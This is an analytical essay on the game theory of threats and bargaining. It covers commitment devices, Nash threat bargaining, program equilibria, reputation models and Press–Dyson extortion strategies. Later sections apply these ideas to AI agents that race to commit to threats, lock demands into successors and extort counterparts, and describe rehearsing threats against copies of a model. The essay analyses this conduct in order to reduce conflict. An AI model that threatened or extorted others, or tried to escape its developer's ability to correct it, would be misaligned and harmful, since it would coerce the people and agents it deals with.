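With the contract, the threatener loses 10 by punishing and 15 by not punishing, so it would punish. A target who knows about the contract expects to lose 50 by refusing and 30 by complying, so it complies. In the earlier notation, the contract raises *q* from 0 to 1, above the threshold of 0.6. The threatener gains 30 and loses neither the 10 nor the 15. Any penalty above 10 would have worked.

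The commitment is weak because the outsider gets nothing if the threatener punishes. After a refusal, both would therefore gain if the threatener paid the outsider, say, $5,000 to cancel the contract, and a target who foresees that deal will refuse. Schelling saw the same problem with the house buyer's bet. One remedy is to bet with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

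Some commitments are physical. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight, which is enough to deter an attack. But Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that to make the enemy retreat, the army has to commit itself to moving forward, as it would by setting fire to the grass behind it while the wind blows towards the enemy.

A bargainer can also send someone who lacks the authority to concede. A company's board may authorize its agent to pay at most $16,000 and be unable to meet again for months. American diplomats have a firmer position when a law fixes their terms and everyone knows that Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. The target of a threat can commit to refusing in the same way. With a time lock on a bank vault, a robber gains nothing by threatening the clerk, who can't open it.

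A bargainer can also commit by staking a reputation. Union leaders who want $2 an hour may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they gave way. This works only if the talks are public, so an employer may insist on secret talks to prevent it. A principle also makes a commitment easier to believe. Nobody would believe that a union would refuse to go below an arbitrary figure of $2.07½, but they might if the union stood by a cost-of-living formula that produced it.

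### Leaving something to chance

Sometimes the threatened harm is so bad for both sides that no ordinary commitment to it would be believable or sensible. If one man in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he instead rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has more reason to row. Schelling's ideal device for creating such a risk is a black box containing a roulette wheel, with a known chance each day of starting a war. It runs until the opponent complies, and its owner cannot stop it.

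Put such a box in the worked example. Each day it inflicts the harm with probability *h*, and meeting the demand takes one day. A target that holds out will lose 50 sooner or later. A target that starts complying at once loses 30 if it finishes in time. If the harm comes first, it loses 50 and has no further reason to comply. Its average loss is 30 + 20*h*, so it should comply. The threatener then expects to gain

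30(1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 30 − 40*h*.

The threatener's average payoff is 29.6 if the daily risk is 1% and 10 if it is 50%. Above 75%, the threatener loses on average even though the target is doing its best to obey. Deterrence does not have this problem, because nothing happens until the target does what the threat forbids. Schelling therefore thought that a small risk could be a necessary part of a compellent threat, and not merely a milder substitute for certain punishment.

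The risk has to be outside the threatener's control. If a government says it will decide at the time whether to retaliate, its opponent may guess that it won't. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a curved slope where a climber might slip despite his best efforts and drag down the adversary roped to him.

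### Nash's bargaining with threats

So far, the target could only take or leave a single demand. When the two sides haggle, a threat works by changing what each would lose if they failed to agree. The mathematician John Nash had already proposed a theory of how two rational parties divide a surplus, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to situations in which they can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarize the game in two stages:

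1. Each side independently chooses what it will do if talks fail. Together, these threats determine the failure point, (*d*₁, *d*₂), which is what each side would receive without an agreement.
2. The two sides then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that failure point. This is the feasible pair of payoffs (*u*₁, *u*₂) that makes the product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂) as large as possible.

Suppose there is 100 to divide, and both sides get nothing if talks fail. If *u*₁ is the threatener's share, the product of the two sides' gains is *u*₁(100 − *u*₁), which is largest at *u*₁ = 50, so they split the money equally. Now suppose the threatener has committed to a punishment that would cost it 10 and the target 50 if talks fail. The failure point is then (−10, −50), and the product becomes (*u*₁ + 10)(150 − *u*₁). This is largest at *u*₁ = 70, so the threatener gets 70 and the target 30.

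More generally, the threatener's share is 50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. A threat that would hurt both sides equally does not change the split, but one that would hurt the target more raises the threatener's share by half the difference, which here is half of 40, or 20.

If the target can make an identical threat against the threatener, the shares are as follows, with the threatener's first:

| | Target makes no threat | Target threatens |
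|---|---:|---:|
| **Threatener makes no threat** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Threatener threatens** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Each side gets 20 more by threatening, whatever the other does. So both threaten, and they split the money equally, as they would have without threats. But if the talks failed, each would now lose 60.

In Nash's theory, both sides know the failure point and settle, so neither ever has to carry out a threat. But the result depends on their being bound to do so. If talks did fail, the threatener would save 10 by not carrying out the threat. A target who expected that would treat the failure point as (0, 0) and insist on 50.

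A partly credible threat can still help the threatener. If both sides know that the threatener will carry out the punishment with probability *q*, the average failure point is (−10*q*, −50*q*) and the threatener gets 50 + 20*q*. A threat with an even chance of being carried out therefore gains the threatener 10. In the take-it-or-leave-it version, the same threat gained nothing, because the target would give up nothing unless *q* exceeded 0.6.

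Abreu and Pearce derived Nash's result without assuming that threats are binding. In their model, two sides keep dealing with each other while they bargain and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Each has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan, and an ordinary bargainer can imitate one. As that chance shrinks towards zero, a bargainer can secure almost all of Nash's share by demanding it every period, accepting nothing less, and meanwhile taking the action that Nash's theory recommends as a threat. The harm comes during the talks, while the other side can still stop it by giving in. The follow-up, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), describes enforcement as much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's original one.

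### When both sides commit

Nash's bargainers commit to threats but leave the division open. If they can also commit to demands, those demands may rule out any deal.

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the two sides know each other's limits, whoever makes a firm offer first wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. But suppose they bargain by post, and an offer binds its author as soon as it is signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, though both would have preferred one.

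In the worked example, the equivalent is a threatener bound to punish and a target bound to refuse. The threatener loses 10 and the target loses 50, the worst result for both. Schelling therefore advised targets to be stubborn or hard to reach before the threatener commits, because doing so afterwards does no good. He also noticed that a party who cannot receive messages may have an advantage. The other side knows that nothing it signs can change that party's mind, so only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

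### Programs that read each other

The letters cause trouble because neither side can see what the other has signed. A conditional commitment, which depends on what the other side has committed to, might avoid this. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* traces the idea from Schelling through Nigel Howard to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. In Howard's 1971 work, one player could respond to the other's fixed action, while in Tennenholtz's 2004 paper both sides can respond to each other's whole strategy.

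In Tennenholtz's program games, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect.

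Now suppose that both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. They cooperate and get 3 each. Anyone who submits a different program meets defection and gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this equilibrium is brittle because it depends on an exact match. Two programs that differ only in a variable name would defect against each other.

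*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program, "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so nobody can exploit it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that when the program plays a copy of itself, the proof exists and both copies cooperate, provided the maximum length is large enough. This holds even though the situation seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

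Other programs simulate their opponents. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that have a small chance at each step of acting without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

These programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The worked example also has more than one equilibrium. In one, the threatener punishes any refusal, the target complies with anyone who is sure to punish, and the target loses 30. In another, the threatener never threatens, the target always refuses, and nobody loses anything. Being able to read each other's code doesn't settle which equilibrium the players choose, and if they prepare for different ones, the target may refuse and be punished. *Policy-Conditioned Policies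 for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also cites a result that the ability to simulate others can leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

Real agents also seldom see each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that others can question but whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are hidden. They represent this by giving each program a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code.

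### Commitment races

If the first to commit wins, everyone has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this rush could be dangerous for advanced AI agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. An agent that commits early can therefore control the behaviour of one that commits later.

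Whether a commitment is "early" here depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it decides, not necessarily on which decides first. An agent that works out what its opponent has committed to, or will commit to, may find that its best response is to submit. So each has a reason to commit before learning or thinking very much, even though both would benefit from thinking longer.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI agents each resolve to resist and punish bullying, but define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, Bob can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives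 Alice about 67 and Bob 33, because Alice could hope for twice as much. If Alice has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, they will fight over the difference, each believing the other is the bully.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this and make better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. Serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but this may not hold for software, which may be much easier to bind to a commitment, harder to retaliate against, and less dependent on its reputation. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was large, and described the post's claims as weakly held.

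*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives a simpler example. Two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight leaves both sides with nothing. If only one side locks in, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If neither does, they split equally. Let *s* be the chance that the other side locks in during the delay. Locking in brings 60(1 − *s*) on average, and waiting brings 40*s* + 50(1 − *s*), so locking in is better when *s* is below 0.2. An agent that is 85% sure its opponent will wait should therefore lock in. If both agents are that sure, both lock in and they fight, because each calculated correctly from a wrong belief about the other.

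The Center points out that two AIs may still clash even if each can promise to drop its demand when the other has made an incompatible one. An AI that expects its opponent to see this promise may worry that the opponent will exploit it by demanding more, and so decide to keep its commitment unconditional.

More transparency could help or hurt. Clifton (2020) notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that a country that closely monitors its rival might discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if others can see it happen. In the 60% example, the fight results from the delay in verification. If verification were instantaneous, the second AI would see the first one's commitment and accept 40%, avoiding the fight, but each AI would still have an incentive to commit first.

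Another idea is to make clashes less destructive. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests graded punishment. Each side commits to taking 51%, destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each side ends up with 47%, since 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47, so together they lose six points but avoid an all-out fight. If each demanded 60%, the same rule would leave each with only 20%, so it works best when the demands are nearly compatible. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, ended up with a similar aim. It first proposed that agents avoid simulating each other until they had committed, but its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw and now hopes only to keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

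### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

In June 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk combined these elements in a general model, presented in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. It starts from program games but lets the players choose their programs at different times and in stages. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over something such as computing power or the terms of a legal settlement. The model divides their dealings at a time *T*, the first moment when each knows the single program the other has committed to.

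Before *T*, each agent can do three things:

- It can make a credible commitment that limits which program it will use. This may be as narrow as choosing one program or as indirect as handing later decisions to a successor. News of the commitment may take time to reach the other agent.
- It can open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to.
- It can prepare, for instance by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

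After *T*, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and what it will do if they don't agree, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the programs divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do.

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree. Alice therefore gets everything if Bob's program accepts any split, they share equally if it insists on half, and they fight if it insists on 70%. Bob would do well to choose a program that insists on half, provided he learns about Alice's program before committing to 70%.

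The channels add a tactic similar to the advantage Schelling saw in being unable to receive messages. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Bob might try to commit to a high demand first, but only if he expects this to influence her. She can close her channel until she is ready, to show him that his demand won't affect her choice. The danger is that Bob may be closing his channel too.

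DiGiovanni's model makes large simplifications. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, for instance about its strength. It includes only two agents, so reputation with others plays no part, and it leaves out the choices of the agents' human developers. Clifton lists three standard explanations, due to the political scientist James Fearon, for why rational parties go to war: they can't credibly commit to a settlement, they have private information, or they are fighting over something they can't divide. The model rules out the first two, and its fights happen because agents commit successfully without knowing enough about each other's commitments.

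The model also assumes less than most of the theory above. The agents need not maximize expected utility, follow any particular decision theory, be able to verify each other's source code or reach an equilibrium. Before *T*, their beliefs about each other may be wrong, as in the 60% example. Because the model is so general, it does not predict how often agents will fight or who will get what. DiGiovanni presents it as a starting point for working out which interventions would reduce conflict.

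### How AI agents could bind themselves

People are limited in what they can commit to. Clifton notes that the law typically does not let a threatener arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. A court would probably not enforce the $15,000 contract in the worked example either. AI agents may have other ways to commit, but some exist today only in simple forms.

The most practical way to commit is to hand a decision to a short program that the other side can read. To test whether language models could understand such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked whether each strategy would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers had replaced the strategies'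 revealing names, and 84% when they had scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Language models also wrote programs to play against each other, after reading the opponent's previous program. But these programs were binding for only one ten-round match, after which the models could rewrite them. Outside a laboratory, the other side would also need to know that the program it had read was the one running.

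An agent can also commit itself by delegating to another agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that future AIs might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Agents can already give each other written instructions, but a language model may misread or ignore them, so they are less binding than a few lines of code.

Changing an agent's own goals is more speculative. A person can't decide to become vengeful for life, but Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could just alter its code. Developers can already change a model's behaviour by training it further, but the other side would have to verify what the training had done. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that neural weights are opaque, unlike readable code. DiGiovanni lists further training, and tools for verifying a model's commitments by examining its internals, among the capabilities that AIs "might develop". The proofs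 in program games concern small, precisely defined programs, and nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave throughout a negotiation.

Even an agent with these abilities might need its developer's cooperation to use them. The developer can usually retrain the agent or shut it down, so a target can appeal to the developer, much as the seller of the house can approach whoever holds the buyer's bet. The threat is then only as firm as the developer's willingness to let the threat stand.

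## What does reputation do for those who threaten and those who refuse?

A threatener that cannot bind itself may still be believed because it carried out an earlier threat, and a target may escape threats because it refused earlier ones. In either case, one side accepts a loss now so that later opponents will expect the same behaviour. In the worked example, a threatener that punishes a refusal loses 10, and a target that refuses a committed threatener loses 20 more than it would by complying. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that accepting such a loss is irrational in the simplest model of reputation.

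### The chain-store paradox

A chain has a store in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. A price war never pays within a single town, but it seems worth fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

In the twentieth town, however, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market whatever it did before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain shares the nineteenth market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he did not expect sensible people to behave that way.

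In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) trace the result to common knowledge. Everyone knows that the chain loses by fighting, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. So even a rival that has watched nineteen price wars must still conclude that the chain will share the twentieth market. The argument also depends on the series of rivals ending. If it never ends, fighting can be rational, but so can many other patterns of behaviour.

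### A small doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson (*Reputation and Imperfect Information*, 1982) and Milgrom and Roberts independently found much the same solution. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, so an ordinary chain can fight to pass for one that does. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, every chain loses by fighting, but the rivals suspect that the chain they face may follow a simple rule such as "always fight".

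The model extends to a target that faces *n* threateners in turn. Each threatener is committed to punishing refusal, can make at most one threat, and knows how the target answered earlier threats. The target is either unbending, meaning it always refuses, or ordinary, with the payoffs of the worked example. A threatener makes its threat only if it believes the chance of compliance is above 25%.

An ordinary target complies in the last round, so the last threatener holds off only if *p*, the probability that the target is unbending, is above 0.75.

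With two rounds left, an ordinary target that complies reveals that it is ordinary. If it refuses, the last threatener may take it for unbending. But if *p*, the initial chance that the target is unbending, is below 0.75, an ordinary target cannot refuse every time, because the last threatener would then learn nothing from a refusal. In equilibrium it refuses just often enough that the last threatener, after seeing a refusal, puts the chance of an unbending target at exactly 0.75. By Bayes' rule that chance equals *p* divided by the overall probability of refusal, which must therefore be *p*/0.75. The first threatener holds off if this probability is above 0.75, which requires *p* to be above 0.75², or 0.5625. Each earlier round multiplies the threshold by 0.75 again, so with *n* rounds left it is 0.75ⁿ.

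Suppose *p* is 0.5 with two rounds left. An ordinary target refuses one time in three, so the overall chance of refusal is two thirds. The threatener makes its threat because it expects to gain 3.3. If the target refuses, the last threatener is indifferent and holds off two times in three. A two-thirds chance of avoiding a loss of 30 is worth 20 to the target, exactly what it loses by refusing.

The result depends on threateners gaining when the target complies and losing when it refuses. Being left alone must also be worth more to the target (30) than what it loses by refusing instead of complying (20), although Kreps and Wilson find a similar pattern, with messier final rounds, when it is worth less. Finally, the target must care enough about the future, because an ordinary target complies with the first threat if each round matters to it less than 40% as much as the one before.

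Threateners can use the same mechanism. Suppose one threatener, with no commitment, meets a series of targets once each. A target complies if it thinks the probability of punishment is above 0.6, so the threshold with *n* targets left is 0.6ⁿ.

| Rounds left | Chance of an unbending target needed to deter threats | Chance of an unbending threatener needed to secure compliance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
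| 2 | 56.3% | 36% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

With these payoffs, a threatener needs much less of a reputation than a target does, because the demand is modest. If the threatener asked for 40 instead of 30, both columns would start at 80% and shrink at the same rate. If it asked for more than 40, the target would have the advantage.

When a reputation for fighting works, there are also few fights to observe. Milgrom and Roberts show that as rivals' initial doubt shrinks towards zero, fighting still has a real chance of deterring entry, but the chance that anyone sees a fight goes to zero. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a reputation can work even if every rival knows that the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

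The 5.6% is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the model's assumptions. In this model, a single concession permanently proves that the target is ordinary, and Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is so powerful partly because it is so easy to destroy. They also suspected that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a model by choosing the right initial doubt, and game theory provides no way to decide which doubts are reasonable. For example, threateners who suspected that some targets always give in would behave differently from threateners who suspected that some never do.

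### When both sides may be obstinate

A threatener that makes only one threat has no reason to look stubborn, but when the same two parties keep meeting, each has a reason to look stubborn to the other. Kreps and Wilson model this case as a game of chicken, in which each side holds out a little longer, hoping the other is about to give in. Every round without a concession makes both look more stubborn.

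With the payoffs of the worked example, the two sides are evenly matched when the threatener's chance of being unbending is the square of the target's, so a target with a 10% chance matches a threatener with a 1% chance. This is because the threatener loses 10 and the target loses 20 in each round of stand-off, while each side hopes to win 30 a round once the other gives in. To keep the target willing to hold out, the threatener has to give in at twice the target's rate, so its reputation for being unbending grows twice as fast if it does not give in. Against a threatener with a 4% chance, a target would need 20% to be evenly matched. A target with only 10% gives in at the outset with probability one half, and if it holds out instead, its reputation doubles to 20%.

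Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied the idea to bargaining over how to divide something. Each side may be an obstinate type that never moves from its opening demand, so an ordinary bargainer has a reason to imitate that type and keep doing so. Once both sides have made their demands, who may make offers and in what order hardly affects the outcome, provided both can make offers often.

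Suppose that two sides have 100 to divide, each demands 60, and each day of delay reduces the value of what either side gets by 1%. Giving in brings 40, so waiting another day loses about 0.4. Winning brings 20 more than giving in, so each side is willing to wait only if the other has about a 2% chance of giving in each day. With both sides giving in at that rate, the dispute has about a 4% chance of ending each day, so it lasts around 25 days on average and loses a fifth of the value. Each side gets 40 on average, the same as if it had given in on the first day.

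Delay wastes the most when there is a real chance that a bargainer is obstinate and the two sides' demands are far apart. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become very rare. If those rare bargainers might make many different demands, the shares depend on how patient each side is. A bargainer who loses half as much from delay as the other gets two thirds of what they are dividing.

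Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this in the laboratory by adding obstinate types to the game. Subjects imitated the obstinate types, as the theory predicts, but some instead opened with a demand that accommodated an obstinate opponent.

### Goliath's curse

Governments that make threats usually threaten much weaker states, and the threats often fail. One explanation is that their strength leads them to demand more. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) adds that a weak target may fight even when it expects to lose, because giving in would invite further demands.

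In the worked example, let *m* be the amount by which complying raises the chance of a later demand for another 30. The target then expects to lose *D* + 30*m* by complying with a demand *D*, and 50 by refusing. If *m* is 0.5, it will accept any demand up to 35. If *m* is 0.9, it will accept no more than 23, so it refuses a demand for 30 that it would have met if it had expected no later demand.

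A threatener that understands this can ask for less or offer something in return, so reputation alone does not explain why threats fail. Sechser argues that strength makes a threatener more likely to underestimate how much giving in would hurt the target's reputation, and so to compensate the target too little. If a threatener believes *m* is 0.5 when it is 0.9, it will ask for 30 and the target will fight.

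Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939. UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* compares this with Ukraine in 2022. In both cases, Moscow's threats failed and the weaker side fought better than the invader had planned for.

Cebul and colleagues think instead that the target expects further demands whatever it does. They cite Thomas Christensen's study of the Korean War, which found that when American troops crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed later American promises of restraint. In the 1990s, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack, no matter how many of their demands it met.

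If later demands will come regardless, *m* is zero, and a target that would lose 50 by refusing should still hand over 30. The rival explanation works only if complying also fails to prevent the harm. In the worked example, the target does better to refuse if complying leaves a chance above 40% of suffering the 50 anyway. It also does better to refuse if the concession would weaken it in the fight it expects, as giving up fortified islands might.

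A smaller demand can persuade a target that worries about its reputation to comply, but it does little to persuade one that expects an attack even if it complies. That target needs a reason to believe the threatener's assurance that it won't attack, such as a record of restraint.

The existing data do not clearly show whether targets refuse threats to protect their reputations or because they fear what the threatener will do next. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, used more than 200 threats and found that states give in more readily when the threatener is poorly placed to make new challenges. Both explanations predict this, because a target that expects no new challenges has little use for a reputation and also has less to fear. A better test would compare refusals that reveal something about how the target will respond to later threats with refusals that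 do not. Cebul and colleagues suggest comparing disputes that resemble likely future ones with disputes that do not. For example, giving up one island reveals more about how a government will treat the next island than about its trade policy.

Several scholars have looked for states that gained a reputation for weakness by giving in to a threat, and have found few. Sechser points out that reputation can still matter. In his bargaining model, a reputation for toughness reduces the demand before the crisis starts, and agreeing to a small demand does not damage that reputation.

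### Extortion without words

Repeated play also allows a party to extort without stating a demand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for an endlessly repeated version that guarantee their user a fixed multiple of the other player's gains, where a player's gains are their average earnings above the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

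The strategy with a multiple of three looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from previous round | Extortioner's gain minus three times the partner's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
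| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it must average zero too. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

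A partner that wants to earn as much as possible should cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, earning 3.73 per round while its partner earns 1.91. Both earn more than they would under mutual defection, but the partner earns much less than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated. Whether the arrangement counts as an offer or a threat depends on whether the baseline is mutual defection or mutual cooperation.

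The partner can resist by cooperating less, and for every point it gives up, the extortioner loses three. If the partner cooperates at random in half the rounds, it earns 1.52 points per round and the extortioner earns 2.56. The extortioner earns more than it would from mutual cooperation only if such a partner cooperates in over two thirds of the rounds. Two extortioners are likely to do badly against each other, because once both have defected in the same round, neither cooperates again.

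In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested these strategies by having volunteers play 60 rounds against computer programs. Some programs extorted by a factor of 3 or 1.5, and others were generous, accepting the larger part of any shortfall from full cooperation. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent. But they earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortionate programs even though refusing lowered their own earnings.

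Extortion was more successful in later experiments. In 2016, Zhijian Wang and colleagues used a longer game and told people they were playing against a computer. The extortionate strategy did better than the generous one, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. People may mind unfairness less when it comes from a machine, or they may need more rounds to learn that resisting does not change how it plays.

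Hilbe, Kristin Hagel and Milinski also asked in 2016 whether people become extortioners. In each group, one randomly chosen member could replace one of the others after every ten rounds. Almost half of the people in that position turned to extortion, and they profited from it. The other players seem to have been less willing to resist when the extortioner could easily replace them.

### Copies and throwaway names

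These models of reputation assume that each party has a single history and keeps the same name. Both assumptions may be false for AI agents. Thousands of copies of one AI model can negotiate at the same time for different principals. The copies are likely to respond to a threat in much the same way, so one copy's response is evidence of how the others would respond.

This could make a reputation for refusing very strong. If a thousand threateners approach the copies one after another and can see how earlier threats went, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model always refuses is enough to deter all but the last 24. But a single visible concession would show that every copy can give in. And if all thousand threats arrive together, the threshold returns to 75%, because no threatener has seen a refusal and there are no later threats for a refusal to deter.

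A threatener with access to the same model may not have to guess how it will respond, because it can rehearse the threat a hundred times in private and count how often the model complies. An ordinary company can bluff about how it would respond, but a model that gives in during realistic rehearsals will probably give in to the real threat. To deter the threat, the model would have to refuse in the rehearsals too, which is difficult unless it refuses threats in general.

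A shared record also means that a principal whose agent refuses loses an extra 20, while the other copies' principals gain most of the protection. Each principal would therefore like its own agent to pay quietly and everyone else's to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a similar case, in which a target splits into many agents with the same values. If the agents coordinate to punish the threatener, it can gain less from each of them but lose just as much. If they don't, it can target them one at a time. The essay leaves open whether splitting up helps on balance. For AI agents, the developer is in the best position to coordinate, because it sets the behaviour of all the copies and has a stake in all of their future dealings.

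Replacing a model brings back Selten's problem. If everyone knows when a model will be retired and that its successor will start with a clean record, the model has no reputation to protect when the last threats before that date are made, just as Selten's chain store has none in the twentieth and last town. A developer can avoid this by keeping the same policy from one model to the next and making sure outsiders know it.

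An agent that can discard its identity can back down from a threat and return under a new name, with no record of having bluffed. Other bluffers will do the same, so targets should expect most threateners with unfamiliar names to be bluffing. In the worked example, the target should refuse if fewer than 60% of them would carry out the threat. Disposable names also ruin any assurance that paying will end the threats, since a target that pays one account may hear from another the next day. A threatener that really means to punish therefore benefits from a long and expensive record under one name, though this also gives victims someone to retaliate against.

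Targets gain less than threateners do from changing names. Threateners usually choose a target for what it owns, such as a company's files or money, and the company still has those after it gives its agent a new account.

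## Does a policy of refusing threats remove the reason to make them?

A target builds a reputation by refusing threats and taking the punishment. If threateners can work out beforehand how it will respond, it may never have to. That is the attraction of a refusal policy, a general rule, adopted before any threat arrives, of not conceding to threats. The argument that such a policy prevents threats has four premises:

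1. The threatener can tell whether the target would refuse.
2. The threatener makes a threat only if it expects to gain from it.
3. The threatener has not committed itself before learning the target's policy.
4. The target really would refuse, even after a threat has arrived and conceding has become the cheaper choice.

If all four are true, nobody threatens a known refuser. In the worked example, a target that would concede loses 30 each time it meets a threatener. A refuser would lose 50 if it had to refuse a threat, but it loses nothing because nobody threatens it.

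### Would a rational target refuse?

Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational target would go through with its refusal. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will have the best effects. Once a target that follows this theory receives a committed threat, it would lose 50 by refusing and 30 by conceding, so it concedes. A threatener who foresees this has a reason to make the threat.

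Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that causal decision theory has an awkward consequence, which is that someone who accepts it should pay a blackmailer but build machines that refuse to pay. They prefer "updateless" theories, on which an agent chooses a policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do for each thing it might observe, and then acts on it. Carlsmith explains in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that such an agent judges whole policies from some earlier state of belief and keeps to the best one even after it has learned more.

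*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A threatener that predicts an agent well has, in effect, a working model of how the agent decides. The agent should therefore choose the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best result, given that the threatener's model will produce the same output.

The main example is a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict the victim perfectly, and she starts the program only if she expects him to pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, so she blackmails him. A victim who follows functional decision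 theory would refuse even after being threatened, so she doesn't start the program.

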